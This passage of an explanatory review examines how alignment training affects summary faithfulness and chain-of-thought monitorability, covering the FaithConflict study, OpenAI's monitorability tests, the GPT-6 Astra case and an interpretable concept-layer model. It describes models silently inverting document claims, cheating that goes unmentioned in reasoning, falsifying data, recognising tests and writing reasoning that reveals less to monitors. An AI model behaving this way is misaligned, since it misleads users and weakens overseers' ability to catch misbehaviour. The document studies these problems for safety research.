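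| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 14.5 | 25.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0 | 1.3 | 56.7 |

Claude refused to summarise 46.6% of these documents. Most of its unfaithful responses concerned stereotypes about social groups. Its summaries of false claims about health and science, which include the vaccine example, were faithful 87.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for GPT-4o. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that faithfulness gets worse as models get better, but the results for these models do not show that hidden changes also become more common.

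### Asking for reasoning first

The team also asked each model to reason about the document's claims before summarising it. This widened the gap in 17 of the 22 checkpoints. Llama 3.1 70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points, the largest gap of any model that reasoned first. The five exceptions were Claude, whose gap barely changed, and the Tulu models that had been through DPO.

However, reasoning first often made the changes easier to see. On opposing safety documents, it cut silent inversions from 27.5% to 14.0% for Llama 3.1 70B, from 46.9% to 22.3% for Tulu 3 70B after DPO, and from 14.5% to 6.2% for GPT-4o. When it reasoned first, Llama hedged or appended a correction in nearly half of its summaries, but its share of faithful summaries fell from 55.7% to 26.4%. GPT-4o's share rose slightly, from 60.4% to 65.8%.

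For Claude, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, the judge also sorted the reasoning into seven types. In *faithful* reasoning, the model treats the claim neutrally and reports it. In a *transparent override*, the model says it will correct the claim. In a *silent override*, it discusses things like style or structure but never mentions the change. In a *rationalised override*, it argues that it should not report the claim because the document is misinformation. In the other three types, the model declares the document fictional, solves the problem independently, or promises to be faithful but changes the claim anyway.

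On opposing documents, DeepSeek's reasoning was faithful in 81.3% of cases and GPT-4o's in 74.3%. GPT-4o's most common failure was the silent override, at 13.4%. Claude produced rationalised overrides in 65.1% of cases, and in 96.7% of cases involving social stereotypes. The rate of broken promises of faithfulness was 0.1% or less for each model.

Zahraei and colleagues consider the rationalised override the most dangerous in practice because it looks responsible even though the model has switched from reporting a claim to judging it. But an observer who knows the user asked for a summary can see from the model's reasoning that the summary may not be faithful. GPT-4o's silent overrides are worse for monitorability because they give no such warning.

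### Real posts

FaithConflict's documents are artificial and present false claims with unusual authority. To test more natural text, the team asked seven models to summarize 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, averaging 38 words each. Depending on the model, between 37.2% and 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful. Asking for reasoning first lowered the rate for every model, from an average of 40.9% to 30.5%, whereas on FaithConflict it usually raised the rate.

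Silent inversion almost disappeared, occurring in 2 of 4,592 responses. The main failure was hedging, and much of it may have been harmless. The judge was told to count phrases such as "according to the document" as hedging when the source states something as fact. But "the author claims" is a normal way to summarise an unsupported Reddit post, and it wouldn't lead readers to think the post says the opposite.

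Because the posts have no confirming versions, these rates don't establish a lower bound on how common the problem is, though Zahraei and colleagues treat them as one. Models might summarise an accurate health post with "the author claims" just as often, in which case the phrase would have nothing to do with whether the claim is true. The posts do show that the high rates of silent inversion on FaithConflict are a poor guide to ordinary use.

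### Taking out the safety data

The most direct evidence about whether alignment causes the gap comes from retraining without safety data. The team trained two versions of the Llama 3.1 8B base model using the Tulu 3 recipe. For one version, they used a language model to find and remove every training conversation in which the assistant refused, warned, moralised or softened its answer for safety reasons. They then repeated some of the remaining conversations so that both versions had the same amount of training.

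| FaithGap, in points | Safety | Capability | Contested | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all data | 17.1 | 10.0 | 0.2 | 9.7 |
| SFT, no safety data | 14.9 | 10.3 | −0.5 | 8.7 |
| DPO, all data | 40.4 | 20.8 | −0.9 | 21.8 |
| DPO, no safety data | 32.9 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 20.2 |

Removing the safety data narrowed the gap on safety documents by 7.5 points after DPO. Because those documents are 41% of the dataset, this lowered the overall gap by only 3.1 points, and about half of that reduction was offset by wider gaps on the other two groups.

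The table suggests that safety training is a smaller cause of unfaithfulness on safety topics than Zahraei and colleagues conclude; they call it a primary driver. Without safety data, DPO raised the gap on safety documents by 18.0 points, from 14.9 to 32.9. With the data, it raised the gap by 23.3 points, so about three quarters of the increase at this stage happened without the safety data. Removing that data also lowered the model's score on the safety tests by nearly 32 points.

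The filter may have missed some safety examples, which would make their effect look too small. It also removed examples that openly add warnings and disclaimers, as a faithful model needs to do when it reports a dangerous claim. A single run of each version doesn't show how much the gap varies by chance. The experiment is still evidence that safety data adds to the problem, but it leaves most of the gap unexplained.

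### Knowledge as a rival explanation

Some of the remaining gap probably comes from models learning to rely on their stored knowledge over the text in the prompt. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared how base and instruction-tuned versions of three small models responded to false factual statements. When the prompt contained one false sentence, for example that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, the base models followed it in 65% to 87% of cases and the tuned models in only 22% to 37%. Which sport Messi plays has nothing to do with human values, so training can make a model override a text for reasons unrelated to them.

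The effect nearly vanished when a longer passage supported the false statement with details, with both versions following the text at least 88% of the time. FaithConflict's documents resemble these longer passages, so a tendency to reject unsupported statements can't fully explain why aligned models changed their content. The tasks also differed, since Pandere and colleagues tested which fact a model would state, not how it would summarise a text.

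Another explanation is the training data. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) finds that few examples in three instruction datasets depend on a supplied text, and argues that models therefore learn to give such text less weight. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) cites a finding by Goyal and colleagues that training on answers already in a model's memory makes it rely more on that memory. Both mechanisms could widen the gap on false facts and mathematics, and also on safety documents, because many of the claims in those documents are false.

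### What the preference data reward

Zahraei and colleagues suspect that models learn from preference data to treat repeating a harmful claim as a far worse mistake than misreporting a document. To check, they had the Tulu 3 reward model score 1,880 pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses written from templates. It did no better than chance on the health misinformation pairs.

The reward model usually scored the faithful response higher, in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, where the average difference in score was also about four times smaller. The team infers that the preference signal is weakest where unfaithfulness is strongest. But the rate for facts and mathematics was 78.0%, almost the same as for safety. For plain factual errors, such as the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth, it was only 23.1%, so the reward model strongly favoured corrections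 that have no bearing on safety.

The reward model's preferences also don't match the behaviour of the trained models. On social stereotypes, the reward model scored the faithful response higher in about 86% of pairs, but only 50.0% of the finished 8B Tulu model's summaries of such documents were faithful. On factual errors, the reward model favoured unfaithful responses, but 67.3% of the Tulu model's summaries were faithful.

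Results changed again when the team used real model outputs instead of templates. On safety topics, the unfaithful responses scored slightly higher on average, but the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The team suggests that these responses gained points for being well written. They claim only that the reward model's preference for faithful answers is weak on safety topics, not that it prefers unfaithful ones.

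DPO doesn't use a reward model, so the scores are only indirect evidence about the preference pairs the model was trained on. They also don't show whether the jump in the gap came from those pairs or from DPO itself. Li and colleagues trained the same models with PPO and DPO and found that truthfulness fell with both, and that most of the loss came from the earlier SFT stage. Zahraei and colleagues leave the same comparison for faithfulness to future work.

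### Attempts at repair

The simplest fix is a sentence or two telling the model to report only what the document states and to add no knowledge or judgement of its own. Across 15 models, this improved faithfulness to opposing documents by a median of 8.8 points. It removed most of the loss in DeepSeek-V3, which rose from 83.2% to 97.0%, and in GPT-4o, which rose from 78.6% to 96.1%.

The instruction not to add corrections or disclaimers made faithfulness worse for four of the 15 models and made no difference for one. Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness fell by 6.6 points overall and by 26.3 points on social stereotypes. Without the instruction, it had often reported the claim and added a separate disclaimer, which counts as faithful. Many of the summaries that replaced these were unfaithful. GPT-4o still inverted some claims despite the instruction, including one that people with mental illness are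 inherently dangerous.

A deeper fix is to change the preference data. The team trained the 8B Tulu SFT model with DPO on 1,119 new pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The resulting model had a gap of 10.7 points, about half the released DPO model's 21.6 under the same conditions.

That comparison makes the repair look better than it was. The starting SFT model had a gap of only 6.3 points, and 88.4% of its summaries of opposing documents were faithful, compared with 86.7% after the new training. Much of the improvement over the released model may therefore have come from leaving out the original preference data rather than adding the new pairs. The team did not test the new model's safety or capability, so it is unclear whether it kept the benefits of the original DPO stage. The new model may just be less aligned, in which case it does not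 show that the loss was fixable.

The team also changed Gemma 3 27B's activations directly. They found a single direction, which they call the *override direction*, that accounts for most of the difference between the model's responses to opposing and confirming documents. On 30 selected safety documents, removing this direction from the activations raised the number of faithful summaries from 18 to 28. Eleven of the 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful, and one faithful summary became unfaithful. On a separate set of 100 documents, pushing the activations along a related direction raised faithfulness from 76% to 93%, though in a smaller test the benefit collapsed at about twice the best strength.

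These results show that a change inside the network can affect whether it reports a claim. They are weak evidence that the change repairs unfaithful summaries in general, because the first test was small and its scoring is doubtful. The team describes the original summaries of all 30 documents as unfaithful, yet their keyword scoring counted 18 of them as faithful. On a smaller set scored by a language model, the same intervention was rated as repairing four of six unfaithful summaries.

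The words associated with the direction also suggest that it has no special connection with honesty. One end is associated with "according" and its translations in more than ten languages, and the other with words such as "despite" and "unfortunately". The direction appears to represent the difference between reporting a source and distancing oneself from it.

### Is an unfaithful summary a lack of transparency?

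These experiments provide little evidence about interpretability, although they suggest that the relevant parts of a network can stay readable. A simple classifier used Gemma's activations to identify whether the model had been given the opposing or the confirming version, and was right 98.2% of the time. Pandere and colleagues also found that conflicts between prompt and memory were resolved by largely the same *attention heads*, the parts that move information between words, before and after tuning. Tuning changed how strongly those heads acted, which fits the evidence that alignment training mostly adjusts what a base model already has.

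But a readable direction at layer 30 doesn't help someone who receives the "no link" summary and cannot tell what the model has done. The model's change is a failure of transparency in the broad sense only when it is hidden. A refusal or an obvious correction also increases the FaithGap, but the reader can tell what the model did.

A harder objection is that changing a dangerous claim may be the right thing to do. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model should stop when a harmless task, such as translation or summarisation, involves harmful material. The paper compares this to a professional translator refusing to translate instructions for making weapons. In its tests of nine models, 40% of requests to summarise harmful text produced harmful output. The paper counts such output as a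 failure of alignment, so even a faithful summary can fail its standard.

Zahraei and colleagues apply their standard only when a model is asked to report what a source says, and the model can add a disclaimer and still count as faithful. Gemma 3 27B added one for 24.4% of the opposing safety documents. Including those, 81.1% of its summaries of these documents were faithful.

A disclaimer would not make weapon instructions safe to pass on. But Chu and colleagues want the model to refuse in such cases, and users can see a refusal. Neither position requires a model to report the opposite of a document's conclusion.

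## Does alignment training make written reasoning less informative?

When asked to reason before summarising a document, some models wrote that they were going to correct its claim, so anyone reading the reasoning would have known not to trust the summary. Developers want to rely on warnings like these. An automated monitor can read far more chains of thought than people can, and can flag or block a response before it does harm. But monitoring works only if training doesn't teach the model to leave the warnings out.

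### Why a chain of thought can reveal a model's reasons

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) distinguishes tasks for which a model must write out its reasoning from tasks for which it only tends to. Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, in which information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model produces a token. The model can feed a result from a late layer back into an early one only by writing it as text and reading it back. If a task takes a long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, the model must therefore write some of them in its chain of thought. People can usually understand these written steps because models learn to write from human text.

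On easier tasks, a model could work out the answer internally, so it writes out its reasoning only out of habit. Training can remove that habit without making the model worse at the task, which makes monitoring the written reasoning less dependable. Changing the conclusion of a one-page document is probably easy enough for a model to do without written reasoning.

A model can also be more candid in its chain of thought than in its answer, because developers often score only the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes the chain of thought as a private space where a model can write anything without penalty. This doesn't apply when a user tells an ordinary chat model to "think step by step", because the reasoning is then part of the response, and training has rewarded responses that look helpful and harmless.

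Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can remove this advantage. Suppose a model reasons that the vaccine document's claim is false and that its summary should say "no link", and a developer penalises such reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by reporting the claim accurately, or by still changing the claim but leaving the change out of its reasoning. Since both responses avoid the penalty, it can't ensure that the model learns to report the claim accurately.

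### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In each, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The tests are of three kinds:

- *Intervention tests* change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
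- *Process tests* use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that only certain theorems can solve. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify which one the model took.
- *Outcome-property tests* ask the monitor to predict something about the result that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

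The score combines two rates:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the monitor flags cases that have the property, and the true negative rate (TNR) is how often it clears cases that don't. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing.

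A monitor that ignores the reasoning and flags a random share $p$ of all cases will score about $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. A score reliably above 0.25 therefore shows that the monitor is getting information from what it reads. A lower score doesn't show that the text is useless, since a monitor that flags too readily or reads carelessly could also score low. The score depends on both the model and the monitor, so a fair comparison of two models needs the same monitor.

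Alignment can also make monitorability harder to measure without reducing it. If a model rarely misbehaves, the monitor has few cases to catch, so its measured true positive rate becomes unreliable. OpenAI suggests relying more on tests of ordinary, harmless reasoning as models improve, but does not know how well these predict whether a monitor would catch real misbehaviour.

In most of the tests, reading the chain of thought worked much better than looking only at actions and answers. OpenAI found its own models generally very monitorable, but monitorability was very low on one test of sycophancy, in which a model changes its answer to please the user. Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the datasets and the scoring code in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), so other developers can run the same tests.

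Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose a simpler check that doesn't require the model to misbehave. A language model rates each chain of thought for *legibility*, or whether a person could follow it, and for *coverage*, or whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models of 2025 received high ratings for their reasoning on difficult benchmarks. But a complete and readable argument may not be the one the model used, so high coverage is weaker evidence about a model's reasons than a successful intervention test. Emmons and colleagues intend the method to supplement, not replace, tests of models that are trying to evade oversight.

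### When a reward for reasoning does damage

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether training on the chain of thought makes it less monitorable. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a framework for predicting the effect before training starts. It separates the reward for the final answer from any reward for the text of the reasoning. The answer reward shapes the computation, because the model has to do whatever work produces a high-scoring answer, while the reasoning reward shapes only the text. The predicted effect depends on whether a model can earn both rewards while describing its computation accurately.

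| How the two rewards relate | Example of a reasoning reward | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| In conflict | A penalty for mentioning cheating, when cheating helps the model pass the programming tests | Falls |
| Independent | A bonus for writing in capital letters | None |
| In agreement | A bonus for logically sound steps, when sound steps lead to better answers | Rises |

Penalizing a model for mentioning its cheating can make its written reasoning less informative, because the model can't accurately describe its computation without mentioning the cheating. Rewarding it for writing in capital letters doesn't have this effect, since it can still describe the cheating in capitals.

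The researchers tested the framework on two tasks: tracking a series of coin flips and inserting a hidden flaw into a program. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. In the coin-flip task, one conflicting reward, a penalty for length, led the model to use abbreviations so terse that an observer could not tell what they referred to. The results support the predicted harm more clearly than the predicted benefit, although monitorability may have had little room to improve.

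Conflicting rewards were also harder for models to learn. Some earlier experiments may have found no damage because their training was too weak or too short to overcome the models' tendency to reason openly.

The framework implies that rewarding harmless-looking reasoning is dangerous mainly when the answer reward is flawed. A penalty for planning to change the claim conflicts with an answer reward that favours the "no link" summary, but if the answer reward favours accurate summaries, an honest model loses no reward to the penalty. Real answer rewards often have flaws, and *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies these flaws as a separate cause of lost monitorability.

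Some developers do grade reasoning for the values it expresses. When DeepSeek trained R1, the reward model for helpfulness scored only the answers, but the one for harmlessness scored the reasoning too. R1 still acknowledged most of the hints in Young's tests, but a harmlessness reward gives it little incentive to hide a hint such as a professor's opinion. Those results are therefore weak evidence of whether R1 would disclose a harmful reason.

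Training can also reward a model for disclosing what influenced its answer. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), one judge reads only the answer and decides whether it matches the one an added influence pushes towards. Another reads only the reasoning and decides whether it gives that influence as a reason. The reward combines both judgements, so it depends on the model's answer as well as its reasoning.

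### Training only the answer can still change the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, shows two reasons why training can make written reasoning less informative even when the monitor that grades the answer never sees the reasoning.

The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so if it learns to make answers look safe, it may generalise and make its reasoning look safe as well. Each word a model writes also depends on the words before it, so if safe-looking reasoning tends to lead to safe-looking answers, rewarding those answers also reinforces that reasoning. In the vaccine example, suppose that reasoning about how to shorten the text is followed by a smooth "no link" summary more often than reasoning that openly discusses changing the claim. Rewarding the summary would then make the open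 discussion less common, even though nobody graded the reasoning.

The paper introduces a mitigation for each problem. Together, they improved both monitorability and task performance over regular training (a *Pareto improvement*). In principle, a developer could weaken the first effect by using separate networks for the reasoning and the answer, and the second by applying the answer's reward only to the words of the answer. The improvement shows that regular training had caused a fixable loss, at least in the settings tested. However, this result is about the tradeoff between monitorability and task performance, and a reward for safe-looking output is only one part of alignment training.

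Human preferences can also shape a model's reasoning indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that if the people who compare answers can see the reasoning, they may prefer answers that come with attractive reasoning. A reward model trained on their choices could pass on some of that preference even if it reads only the answers. The researchers also warn that if developers repeatedly use chains of thought to find cheating, fix the tasks that allowed it, and train again, the cheating most likely to survive is the kind that the reasoning doesn't mention.

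These arguments apply directly to preference optimisation, which trains models on how their answers look to people. The size of the effect in ordinary post-training is still unclear. To measure it, researchers would need to score one model's monitorability before and after preference optimisation, comparing a version where graders see the reasoning with one where they don't.

### When OpenAI graded reasoning by accident

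OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models. In 2026 it disclosed that a new automated system had found accidental violations of this policy in some training runs for released models. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and two "mini" models.

OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an outside assessment by Redwood Research, judges that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised.

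The incident suggests that a limited amount of grading doesn't always cause visible harm, which is consistent with the finding that models are slow to stop reasoning openly. But the incident is weak evidence that stronger or longer grading would be safe. OpenAI still expects that enough pressure on the chain of thought would reduce monitorability, and it kept its policy.

### Training on answers that a program can check

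Reinforcement learning could reduce monitorability even if nobody grades the reasoning or rewards the appearance of the answer. Limits on length encourage a model to write less, and a long training run could cause its language to drift from ordinary English. In 2025, OpenAI checked two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little after that. OpenAI concluded that training at that scale did not meaningfully reduce monitorability, but noted that it had only two data points and that much larger runs might have a different effect.

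*Monitorability as a Free Gift* looked at the same question in two small models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. It trained them with RLVR on mathematics, programming, science, or *instruction following*, which here means meeting requirements that a program can check. The reward depended only on correctness and format. The table shows the change in g-mean², averaged over both models.

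| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Programming | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably overstated, because each is the best score from any checkpoint in the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Some losses are also not visible in the averages. Training Qwen3-4B on science made it considerably less monitorable on programming questions and on a test of whether models conceal what they can do.

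Instruction-following data helped even when it came last. Qwen3-4B's highest score was 0.542 after training on the other three kinds of data, and 0.639 after a further stage of instruction-following training. The smaller model's highest score rose from 0.420 to 0.566. The extra stage increased training from 800 to 1,200 steps, so longer training may explain part of the difference.

In these experiments, the kind of training affected monitorability more than the skill it produced. Among models that had not trained on instruction-following data, those that were better at following instructions were no more monitorable. Greater capability does not explain the gains either, because training only on instruction following made the smaller model more monitorable but worse at other tasks.

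Of the four kinds of data, instruction following is the closest to alignment, because it rewards a model for doing what the user asked. But a program can't check whether an answer respects someone's dignity the way it can check whether the answer has three paragraphs. So the study is better evidence against a general conflict between capability and monitorability than against one between alignment and monitorability.

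The study also examined why monitorability rose. More monitorable checkpoints usually wrote more predictable text, and both their reasoning and their answers relied more on the prompt. Surprisingly, their answers relied less on the reasoning. Most of the tests add a hint to the prompt, so a model could score well just by repeating the prompt, as in the inserted-word test, even if its written reasoning had little effect on its answer.

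To check whether higher monitorability scores reflected a closer link between reasoning and answer, the study changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and measured whether the answer changed with it. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability scores usually did better on this test. The smaller model's results were mixed, so some of its gain in monitorability may not reflect a closer link.

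In the smaller model, average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, perhaps because the model solved too few of the hard ones to learn a consistent way of reasoning. Raising the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens also reduced monitorability, from 0.36 to 0.29. This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that models are easier to monitor when they reason for longer, because OpenAI compared different amounts of reasoning in finished models, while this study changed how much a model could write during training.

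### The monitorability tax

Larger models can do more reasoning internally for each word they write, so they may write less of it in the chain of thought. To test this, OpenAI pretrained a series of models with amounts of computing power that differed by up to a factor of about 100, gave them all the same reinforcement learning, and compared their monitorability at equal levels of capability.

A smaller model that reasoned for longer could often match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But the extra reasoning takes more computing power, and the larger model would usually have given slightly better answers if it had used that power to reason for longer. OpenAI uses the term *monitorability tax* for what developers give up by choosing the more monitorable option.

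Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model solves 70% of a set of problems with brief reasoning. With more computing power, it could reason for longer and solve 76%, with a monitorability of 0.6. A smaller model using the same total computing power could solve 74%, with a monitorability of 0.8. Choosing the smaller model would raise monitorability by 0.2, and the tax would be the two-percentage-point drop in problems solved.

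OpenAI describes the loss of capability as small. However, it trained each model only once, and one middle-sized model did not fit the trend. The capability tests were also similar to the training tasks, and the comparison did not account for how long users would wait for an answer. The tax is a trade-off between monitorability and capability or cost. Alignment would impose it only if acting on human values required a larger model.

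### A model that became better aligned and harder to monitor

In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but less monitorable. A trade-off between alignment and monitorability would produce this pattern.

Some of the evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol comes from a simulation in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Both models continued the same 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. A monitor for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's.

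This comparison may make the improvement in alignment look too large. OpenAI's production monitor reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. If the simulation's monitor did the same and Astra's reasoning reveals less, that monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. This probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because serious misbehaviour is often visible in the actions themselves.

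Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, ran a test that did not depend on a monitor in this way. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra often wrote that it was being tested (in 41.1% of samples at one setting), so Apollo does not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as strong evidence about Astra's alignment.

The evidence for lower monitorability comes from an updated version of the tests that OpenAI introduced in 2025. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them almost empty. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more.

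In two tests the gap remained even with longer reasoning. One used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion influenced Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning often gave what looked like an independent justification. Yet Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so on this test Astra was more open with the user even though its reasoning was less informative to the monitor. Across all the tests, monitors that saw only actions and answers did better with Astra, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

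OpenAI found that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than earlier models could, so it has to write down less. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. When told to follow a rule about the reasoning's form, such as using only lowercase letters, it succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length chains of thought, compared with 16.1% for Sol. This control increased during Astra's reinforcement learning. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not grade the reasoning directly to any significant extent, and does not think changes in the model's design explain the greater control.

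*Astra is hard to monitor*, a September 2026 post on LessWrong, accepts that greater capability explains much of the decline but argues that the decline is too large for capability to be the only cause. The post suggests *recurrent depth* as another possible cause. This design feature lets a model do more internal computation before it writes, although OpenAI considers its effect minimal so far. The post also suggests that models may now learn from their training data that developers read their reasoning.

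The Astra case shows that developers cannot assume better alignment will make a model more monitorable. It also limits how far the reassuring results from 2025 apply to newer models. It does not show that alignment training made Astra less monitorable, because the two finished models differ in much more than their alignment.

### Who gets to read the reasoning

Ungraded reasoning may be offensive or wrong, or may embarrass the developer, so OpenAI keeps the raw chain of thought from users. Korbak and colleagues explain that publishing it would put developers under legal and commercial pressure to make it look safe, and that training it to look safe could make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues do not recommend either publishing or hiding it.

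If the developer hides the reasoning text, it can still read why a model gave an answer, but users see only the answer and whatever explanation comes with it. That explanation may be much less revealing. When OpenAI asked its models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used a hint, the new chain of thought gave a monitor more information than the reply alone. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their answers to users. Similarly, Young found that models often mention a hint in their reasoning but leave it out of the answer.

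Outside evaluators can face the same restriction. Apollo could read Astra's chain of thought for two of its three days of testing but had no access to Sol's. It therefore had to compare Astra with an older model, GPT-5.5, to judge whether Astra recognised tests more often than earlier models did. Some developers allow access, and OpenAI's 2025 study included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models because their full reasoning was available.

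Developers could also let selected outsiders read the reasoning without showing it to every user. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes giving third parties access and publishing four indicators. Two describe the quality of the reasoning, namely its naturalness and faithfulness. The other two measure how much misbehaviour monitoring detects and how much monitoring improves when it includes the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none had reported all four, though at least one company had reported each indicator.

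Korbak and colleagues want developers to use monitorability scores when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability falls during training, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint. But they accept that a developer could reasonably keep the newer version if grading the reasoning made the model much better aligned and only slightly less monitorable. A developer would need to measure both effects to make that decision well, and outsiders could check the decision only if the developer published the results.

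## Can a model be trained to be both aligned and transparent?

When a model becomes less transparent, developers could change how they train it instead of returning to an earlier checkpoint. Some researchers build readable parts into the network. Others reward explanations that match what the network does, or leave the network opaque and make the alignment step readable. Several of these attempts made models more transparent with little loss of capability. Few of them checked whether the model acted on human values, so they are stronger evidence that transparency is compatible with capability than that it is compatible with alignment.

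### Building concepts into the network

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) introduced Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the company Guide Labs. A language model's last step turns its internal state into a score for every word it could write. Steerling-8B has a *concept layer* just before that step.

The team first used language models to compile a library of more than 33,000 concepts, from subjects such as state elections to tones such as sarcasm. It then labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with these concepts and trained Steerling to detect them while learning to predict the text. In a blind test on a sample of concepts, people rated how well names fitted the evidence. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

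An ordinary model computes the score of a word $y$ as $h \cdot W_y$, where $h$ is the final internal state and $W_y$ is the vector for that word. The concept layer splits $h$ into parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $k_i$ is how strongly the model detects library concept $i$, and $K_i$ is that concept's direction. The second sum covers about three times as many other concepts, which the model learned without labels. The remainder, $\varepsilon$, is everything the concepts leave out. Multiplying each part by $W_y$ gives its contribution to the word's score, and these contributions add up exactly to that score.

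The parts add up only because the remainder, $\varepsilon$, absorbs any error, and they would add up even if the concept directions were random. The size of the remainder and whether the concepts do what their names suggest matter more. During training, the team randomly dropped parts of the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. In the finished base model, concepts supplied about 88% of the word scores by magnitude. The team also tried removing the remainder completely, but in this design that reduced the model's capability too much.

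The 88% also includes the unlabelled concepts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the word "no" in the vaccine summary scores 8, with 2 from library concepts, 5 from unlabelled ones and 1 from the remainder. Concepts then supply seven eighths of the score, but those that people defined in advance supply only a quarter. Even that quarter shows only that, say, the concept of vaccine safety favoured the word "no". The network that detected the concept is still a transformer with billions of parameters, and the layer doesn't show how it did so. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

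At the end of the main training run, the team turned up 72 random concepts one at a time and had a language model judge whether the text changed to match. Turning up a concept expressed it more strongly than asking for it in the prompt did (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the text was much worse (0.97 against 1.59 for quality). Some rarer concepts never became active. After extra training that partly taught the model to respond to such changes, the scores rose to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality. Turning up a concept therefore affects the output roughly as its name suggests, but it still harms the writing.

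### What the concept layer costs

To estimate how much a concept layer reduces capability, the team trained many small models with and without one, varying the computing power by a factor of about 1,000. The layer made predictions slightly worse, by an amount that did not grow with scale. Its share of the parameters also fell, from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling. All four of the team's interpretability measures improved with more computing power, which is evidence against the capability claim. But the estimate of the reduction in capability is rough, because the library was the same size in every model and took up most of the smallest ones. This made the smallest models look worse and exaggerated the improvement with scale.

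The claim that Steerling comes within about 10% of its peers applies only to its base version, which averaged 51.6 on seven standard tests. Six open models of similar size, trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power, averaged 57.8. After supervised fine-tuning to follow instructions, Steerling was about 26% behind, averaging 33.6 on a different set of six tests, compared with 45.4 for five other post-trained models. The concept layer may not be the cause, because the models differed in their data and post-training.

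Most of the interpretability measures held up under SFT, during which the team kept training the concept layer.

| Measure | Before SFT | After SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Share of word scores supplied by concepts (higher is better) | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concepts' names and the words they favour, out of 5 (higher is better) | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| Error in detecting concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
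| Overlap between library and unlabelled concepts (lower is better) | 1.55 | 2.86 |

The overlap nearly doubled, even though the training included a penalty meant to keep it low. With more overlap, the unlabelled concepts may carry information that belongs to a library concept, in which case someone reading the list of contributions would misjudge that concept's importance.

Madsen and colleagues stopped post-training at supervised fine-tuning, so they did not test preference optimisation, the stage at which silent changes to summaries rose sharply in Tulu 3. They suggest that future rewards could depend on which concepts a model uses, but they have not tried this. Guide Labs offers Steerling through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models can be made interpretable with little sacrifice.

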